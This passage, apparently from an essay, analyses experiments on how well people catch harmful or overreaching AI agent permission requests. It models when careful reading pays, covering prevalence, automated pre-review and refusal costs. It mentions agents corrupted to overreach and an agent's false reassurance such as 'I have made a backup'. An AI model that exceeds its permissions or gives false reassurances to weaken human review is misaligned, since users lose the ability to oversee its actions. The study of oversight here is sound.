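| Yan, set own rules | About 52% | 33.2% |
| Yan, model reviewed first | 70% | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 50% | 75.8% |

The first row fits the prevalence effect, since people caught the fewest harmful requests in the one study where such requests were rare. Rarity could also explain why the testers did worse as sessions went on, even if they weren't tired. Each harmless prompt was a reason to expect another. With no other information, someone could estimate the risk using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. It gives a one in seven chance that the next prompt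 is harmful after five harmless prompts, and one in 52 after 50. The testers probably started with much lower estimates than these, but theirs would have fallen too.

Rarity does not explain the results in the other rows well. Hossain and colleagues made half of the requests harmful in every group, yet people refused between 45 and 76 per cent of the harmful ones, depending on what they saw. Li and colleagues corrupted the agent in every task, yet few people noticed, and frequent harm won't make people vigilant if they don't recognise it.

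Yan's experiment has the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that rarity weakens scrutiny. When a model reviewed the actions first, people had fewer requests to answer, and 70 per cent of those were overreach. Both the lighter load and the higher prevalence should have made them stricter, but they refused a slightly smaller share of the overreach than people who answered every request. Yan did not test the difference between these two groups, and it could easily be chance. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Higher prevalence may still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely given this result.

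One possible reason is that harmful requests were common in both groups. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose by only nine percentage points when prevalence fell from 50 to 10 per cent, so a rise from 39 to 70 per cent may not change much. People may also have thought that fewer than 70 per cent of the requests were harmful, since someone who saw nothing wrong with travel insurance wouldn't have counted it as overreach. Or they may have relied on the model's review, even though it had sent them these requests because it hadn't cleared them. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against expecting people to become careful just because software has removed the routine requests.

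### What else could explain the gap

Wording is an obvious rival explanation. Anthropic's testers saw commands, while Yan's participants read plain sentences.

Expertise doesn't explain the gap in any simple way, because Yan's participants did better than professional testers even though Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry. But the testers had harder material, and nobody has given both groups the same requests.

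The stakes were low in all three experiments, but a difference in stakes could still matter if a disposable coding environment feels less real than an imagined trip to the airport.

Sessions were also shorter in the other two experiments, where nobody answered more than 18 requests, while some of Anthropic's testers had already answered more than 50. That probably explains part of the testers' poor result, but most of their failure came early. It may matter more that the other participants' whole task was judging requests, whereas the testers were doing a coding job that the prompts interrupted.

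These factors all changed together, so the data cannot separate their effects from each other or from the effect of prevalence. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary prevalence, but such experiments would take a lot of each participant's time. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a participant would have to answer 600 requests to see six harmful ones, which would take five and a half hours at the 33 seconds per request people took with the organised evidence. Another design would have everyone answer 100 requests, with the same harmful one at the end, and vary only how many of the earlier ones were harmful. Wording, stakes and session length would then be the same for everyone. Only the last answer would count, so the experiment would need hundreds of people, but each would spend much less time on it.

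### When careful reading pays

Rarity also affects whether a user should read every request carefully. Let *p* be the prevalence and *d* the added chance that careful reading catches a harmful request. Let *L* be the loss if she approves one, and *c* the extra time that careful reading takes. Measure *L* and *c* in the same unit, such as seconds of her time. Careful reading then pays on average when

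*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Two of these numbers come from Hossain and colleagues. Compared with the short description, the organised evidence took people 16.9 seconds longer at the median and helped them catch 30.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Suppose that approving a harmful request wastes ten hours of work, or 36,000 seconds. The break-even prevalence is then 16.9 ÷ (0.308 × 36,000), or about 1 harmful request in 650.

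Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 200 requests a day, the extra reading takes 56 minutes. It saves about six hours of expected losses a day if one request in 100 is harmful, but only about seven minutes if one in 5,000 is, and then a developer can reasonably skim. In the earlier example, automated review blocks most of the harmful actions and lowers the rate from one in 100 to one in 900. Careful reading saves more time than it takes at the first rate but not at the second.

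Careful readers also refuse some requests they should have allowed. People with the organised evidence refused 5.8 percentage points more of the harmless requests than people with the short description. The difference may be chance, but it matters because nearly all requests are harmless. If *f* is the added chance of a wrong refusal and *F* is the time it costs, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

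If the user needs five minutes to get the agent going again, wrong refusals take up about as much time as the reading, and the break-even prevalence doubles to about 1 in 320. If she needs half an hour, it rises to about 1 in 90. If she can reverse a wrong refusal with one click, the break-even prevalence barely changes.

### How the three differences move the terms

Naming a specific action raises *d* if the user can tell what the action will do. For certificate warnings, *d* is close to zero because most people cannot check them. Details also take time to read, which raises *c*. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact file and recipient added 7.1 seconds per request and raised the share of harmful requests that users caught by 11.7 percentage points. If approving a harmful request loses ten hours, showing these details saves time overall when more than about 1 request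 in 590 is harmful.

Looking longer at the box for `python3 setup.py` does not increase *d*. Opening the script may increase it a lot, but suppose that takes 20 minutes and catches 80 per cent of harmful scripts. It is then worth the time only if at least one script in 24 is harmful.

Delegating a task can raise or lower both *d* and *c*. Knowing what she asked for helps the user spot a wrong step and saves her time. But if the request interrupts other work, she may not recall what she asked for, and returning to that work adds to *c*. Delegation also tends to keep *p* low, because most steps towards a goal she chose are steps she wants. By contrast, the malware and phishing warnings that Akhawe and Felt counted were nearly all correct, so *p* was close to one. Delegation raises *F* too, because a refusal may halt work the user wants done.

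When the agent writes the request, an explanation that the user can check lowers *c*. An explanation that gives only reasons to approve may lower *d*. A false reassurance such as "I have made a backup" lowers the loss the user expects but not the real *L*, so she may stop reading when reading would still be worthwhile.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats *d* as fixed, but Hossain and colleagues measured it when half the requests were harmful. If rarity or repetition makes careful readers less careful, *d* falls along with *p*, and reading loses value for both reasons. If *d* fell from 30.8 to about 9 points, the same proportional drop as in the catch rate of Anthropic's testers over a long session, the break-even prevalence would rise to about 1 in 190.

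Nobody knows *p* in ordinary use, and it is hard to estimate from blocked actions. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions. But if each session had about 26 reviewed calls, the 0.4 per cent rate of wrongful blocks in Anthropic's earlier test would produce the same figure even if every action were harmless.

An average loss is also a poor guide when one mistake could ruin a business, since no amount of saved time would make up for that. Much of the loss may fall on an employer or a customer, in which case *L* overstates the user's reason to read. Even her own stake may not keep her attentive. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that prevalence affected performance more than reward did.

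The model also does not predict what people will do. Yan's participants would have lost nothing by approving everything, so they had nothing to gain from reading carefully, but those who answered every request still refused most of the overreaching requests.

Finally, the model assumes the user reads every request with the same care. If ten of her 200 daily requests would send something outside the company, she can read those ten closely in under three extra minutes. If half of the harmful requests are among them, she gets half the benefit of reading all 200 closely in a twentieth of the extra time.
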